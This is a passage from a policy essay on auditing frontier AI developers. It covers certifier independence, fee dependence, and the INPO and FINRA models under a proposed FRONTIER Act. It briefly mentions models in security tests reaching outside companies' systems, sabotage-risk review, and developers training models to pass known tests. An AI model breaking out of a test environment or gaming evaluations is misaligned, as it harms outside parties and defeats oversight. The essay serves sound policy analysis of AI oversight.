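| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company is complying even if it is trying to cheat | It may have used an entirely new method of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

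Brundage and colleagues stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from its models among the first level 1 audits. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might be ready by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

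The higher levels address risks that a careful test of one model cannot detect. A developer has many models, including research versions and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor may correctly find that the best-known product is safe and never see a more dangerous model used inside the company. A model can also become less safe after the audit if the company loosens a filter or gives it a new tool.

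Brundage and colleagues require that someone other than the audited company pay for a level 3 assessment. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would have much of the access that level 3 needs, because it could demand any record reasonably necessary for its work. But if the developer pays the IVO, the assessment could not count as level 3.

Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public reports on audit capacity, published at least quarterly. They worry that demanding more audits than the field can carry out will encourage auditors to cut corners. As a rough estimate, if each developer needs 20 specialists, as in the earlier example of a public agency, six developers would need 120, about as many as the AI Security Institute's whole technical staff. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics and graduate students to do some of the work.

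### Half of a certifier's income

Suppose a yearly examination costs $6 million, enough to pay 20 specialists $300,000 each. Six developers would together spend $36 million a year, less than half of the AI Security Institute's £66 million budget. If three certifiers had two clients each, each certifier would earn $12 million from this work, half of it from each client.

| Certifiers sharing six clients equally | Clients each | Share of income from one client |
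|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 17% |
| 2 | 3 | 33% |
| 3 | 2 | 50% |
| 6 | 1 | 100% |

Accountants would see a problem in every row of this table. IESBA's *Revisions to the Fee-related Provisions of the Code* (2021), part of the profession's international ethics code, treats payment by the client as normal but states that it always gives the auditor a financial interest in pleasing the client. The rules become stricter when one "public interest entity", such as a listed company, provides more than 15 per cent of an audit firm's total fees. After two years above that level, the firm must consider having an outside accountant review its work before it gives an opinion. After five, it must normally give up the client. ICAEW, the English accountancy body, has adopted the same threshold (*Fees charged to audit clients*).

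Even a certifier with all six clients would get more than 15 per cent of its income from a single client, so certifiers would need other income however the clients were shared out. A certifier would need a total income of $40 million for a $6 million client to make up only 15 per cent of it. With two such clients, it would have to earn $28 million from other work. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit firms could also serve smaller AI companies, or that AI might need a higher threshold. Serving smaller AI companies would make a certifier less dependent on one client but just as dependent on the AI industry, from which the FRONTIER Act requires it to be independent. A company like UL Solutions has an advantage because it also earns income from testing many other products.

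A client's share of the whole firm's revenue can understate its importance, though. Enron paid Arthur Andersen $52 million in 2000, less than 1 per cent of the firm's worldwide revenue, but was a very important client for the Houston office. The accountants' code also warns against relying on one client for a large share of a partner's or an office's revenue. If UL Solutions set up an AI team with two clients, the team's managers might fear losing one of them almost as much as the owners of a small certifier would.

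The code also allows an auditor to stay longer than five years if there is no workable alternative and a regulator or professional body agrees that this is in the public interest. In a market with three certifiers, this exception could easily apply in most cases. Even if the certifiers did exchange clients after five years, each would still earn half its income from one client.

Hiring two certifiers for every developer would do more. With two full examinations of each developer, the three certifiers would have four clients each, and each client would provide 25 per cent of a certifier's income. This would still not satisfy the accountants' code, under which a second audit firm counts as a safeguard only if each firm does enough work to take full responsibility for the opinion and only one of them is over the 15 per cent threshold. The second certifier would therefore need plenty of other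 income. Even so, the agency could compare two opinions on the same company. But the cost would double to $72 million, and the number of specialists needed would double to 240, when even 120 may be hard to find.

### What dependence does to the threats

A certifier can resign as a last resort against a stubborn client, but a certifier with two clients would lose half its income and have no work for 20 of its 40 specialists. The developer has much less at stake financially, because a $6 million fee is less than 0.2 per cent of yearly development spending, even for a company that barely meets the top-tier threshold.

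A shortage of certifiers partly protects each one from a developer's threat to leave, because the developer can't easily switch if the other two are fully booked. This protection disappears as soon as a rival has room for another client, and supporters of competition want rivals to grow.

The agency would have similar difficulty revoking a licence. Closing one of the three certifiers would leave two developers without an examiner, and each remaining certifier would have to grow by half to take on one of them. The section of the FRONTIER Act that requires an IVO has no grace period for a developer whose IVO loses its licence. Read literally, it could make both developers liable for up to $1 million a day for a failure that was not theirs. The Under Secretary could address this in the regulations, but otherwise those developers would have a strong reason to lobby for their certifier to keep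 its licence.

Examiners who leave a certifier also have few places to go, and will probably look for a job at one of the six developers or at a rival certifier. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for moves between certifiers and developers, in both directions. If the ban covers only the examiner's own clients, the examiner can still join one of the other four developers, any of which might later become a client. If it covers all six, it rules out most of the best-paid jobs in the field, and the certifier will find it harder to recruit.

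Hiring developers' former staff creates another difficulty, because many of them hold shares in private companies and can't sell them quickly. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in a company they audit, but would let recent employees do narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction. This is a sensible compromise while experts are scarce, but the person who best understands a test may then have a financial interest in its result.

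Access also becomes harder to enforce. Most outside evaluators today can use a model only as an ordinary customer does. The FRONTIER Act would give an IVO a right to more access, but a developer could still answer slowly or argue that a record isn't reasonably necessary. The IVO would then have to describe any material limit on its access in its report, and it could refer the developer to the Attorney General. But with half its income at stake, the IVO might accept a little less than it asked for. Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI auditors adopt a useful rule from accounting. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion from the refusal.

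### Accidents during the examination

In 2026, security tests of AI models run with Irregular reached the systems of outside companies. In such tests, a model attacks a computer network that is supposed to be simulated and isolated. If the model can reach the internet, the test can harm people unconnected to the developer or the evaluator.

Certifiers will often handle models in their most dangerous form, with safeguards switched off, to find out what the models can do. Certifiers' laboratories therefore need supervision as well as their reports. The FRONTIER Act requires licence applicants to describe their methods, subcontractors and staff, but not how they will contain the models they test. The Under Secretary could add this requirement by regulation.

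The reporting rules have a similar gap. A developer must tell the government about a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control over a model, within 72 hours of learning enough to believe one has happened. The bill has no matching rule for an IVO whose test goes wrong. On a literal reading, the bill's immunity might even protect an IVO that caused a catastrophe by testing a model carelessly.

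Someone other than the certifier and its client should investigate such accidents. The developer may have supplied the wrong settings and the certifier may have failed to check them, so each has a reason to blame the other or to agree on a vague account. The agency can easily suspend a certifier during the investigation if there are many others. If there are only three certifiers, the agency has to weigh the risk of another accident against leaving two developers unexamined.

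### The nuclear industry's inspector

With so few clients, one examiner for the whole industry might work better than a market. American nuclear power has had such a body since 1979, when electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident at Three Mile Island. Brundage and colleagues cite the accident as having set back the whole industry, including its safer companies. Each nuclear operator therefore had a reason to care how the others ran their plants.

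INPO sends teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, to inspect and grade every nuclear power station. The companies' chief executives learn the grades at a meeting together, so the head of a badly run plant has to face people who could suffer from its mistakes. INPO also shares its grades with the industry's mutual insurer, which considers them when setting premiums. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission still licenses the plants and bases its own inspectors at them.

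This arrangement would suit AI in some respects. Like nuclear operators, leading AI developers have reason to fear that one company's disaster would bring strict laws for them all, and a shared insurer could charge higher premiums to those with poor safety grades. But the electricity companies that founded INPO mostly served separate regions and did not compete for customers, so they could let one another's engineers inspect their plants without losing much. An AI developer would be far more reluctant to let a competitor's researchers examine its next model, so the inspectors would have to come from elsewhere.

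INPO also keeps its grades from the public, which encourages operators to be candid with it. The FRONTIER Act instead requires developers to publish a version of each report. An AI body modelled on INPO might learn more than an IVO but tell the public less. This secrecy is easier to accept when a strong public regulator independently inspects the same plants, but the United States does not yet have such a regulator for AI.

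### FINRA and the Hassabis proposal

FINRA, the securities brokers' self-regulatory body, is a more formal model. It writes and enforces rules, supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, and can fine a firm or expel it from the business. A single examiner can still miss serious wrongdoing. FINRA's own 2009 review found that it had missed several opportunities to investigate the brokerage involved in Allen Stanford's fraud.

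On 14 July 2026, Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be a US standards body with independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI on its board, funded mostly by industry. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model from any country would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if necessary.

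The idea quickly attracted interest. Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) described growing support a week after Hassabis published his plan. Hassabis wanted the body to start work before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all favoured bodies that could set standards, certify compliance and limit access to models they considered too dangerous. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, cites a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA. The narrower White House Accord, in September, committed each company to engage an external auditor.

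Hassabis would define a frontier model by its score on regularly updated benchmarks. This is better than the FRONTIER Act's financial test, because it would cover a start-up with a very capable model and little revenue. His timetable is less convincing, because a review of up to 30 days is about as long as a short audit at level 1, from which Brundage and colleagues would draw only limited conclusions. A review tied to release could also miss a model that a company uses only internally.

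The body would also depend on the companies it examined. FINRA has thousands of member firms, so it can risk offending any one of them. If six AI developers paid equally for a standards body, each would provide about 17 per cent of its income. Any of them could also refuse to submit a model during the voluntary stage. Hassabis would let developers advise on the first tests, though he wants the body to write its own secret tests later so that companies can't train their models to pass. Congress could reduce this dependence by setting the fees in law and making the reviews compulsory from the start.

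### What a single body would lose

With a single certifying body, developers could not shop among certifiers, and the body would not face commercial pressure to work quickly and cheaply. But nobody could compare its work with another certifier's.

The loss of comparison between certifiers may be smaller than it seems, because certifiers with different clients are hard to compare anyway. A single body would examine all six developers by the same method, so it could compare them much more easily, as INPO compares power stations. However, it might overlook the same weakness in all of them.

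The remedy is to keep several testing teams but not let developers choose between them. Hassabis wants independent auditors to help his standards body with its assessments. The body could assign two of these teams to each developer, pay both from the common fund and publish any important disagreement. Brundage and colleagues would keep a market of auditors and create a non-profit "auditor of auditors". The government would approve the non-profit's standards, and the non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Outsiders would hold a large share of the seats on its board, to stop either AI companies or audit firms from controlling it. Developers could still choose their auditor, so the non-profit would have to catch lenient auditors after developers had hired them.
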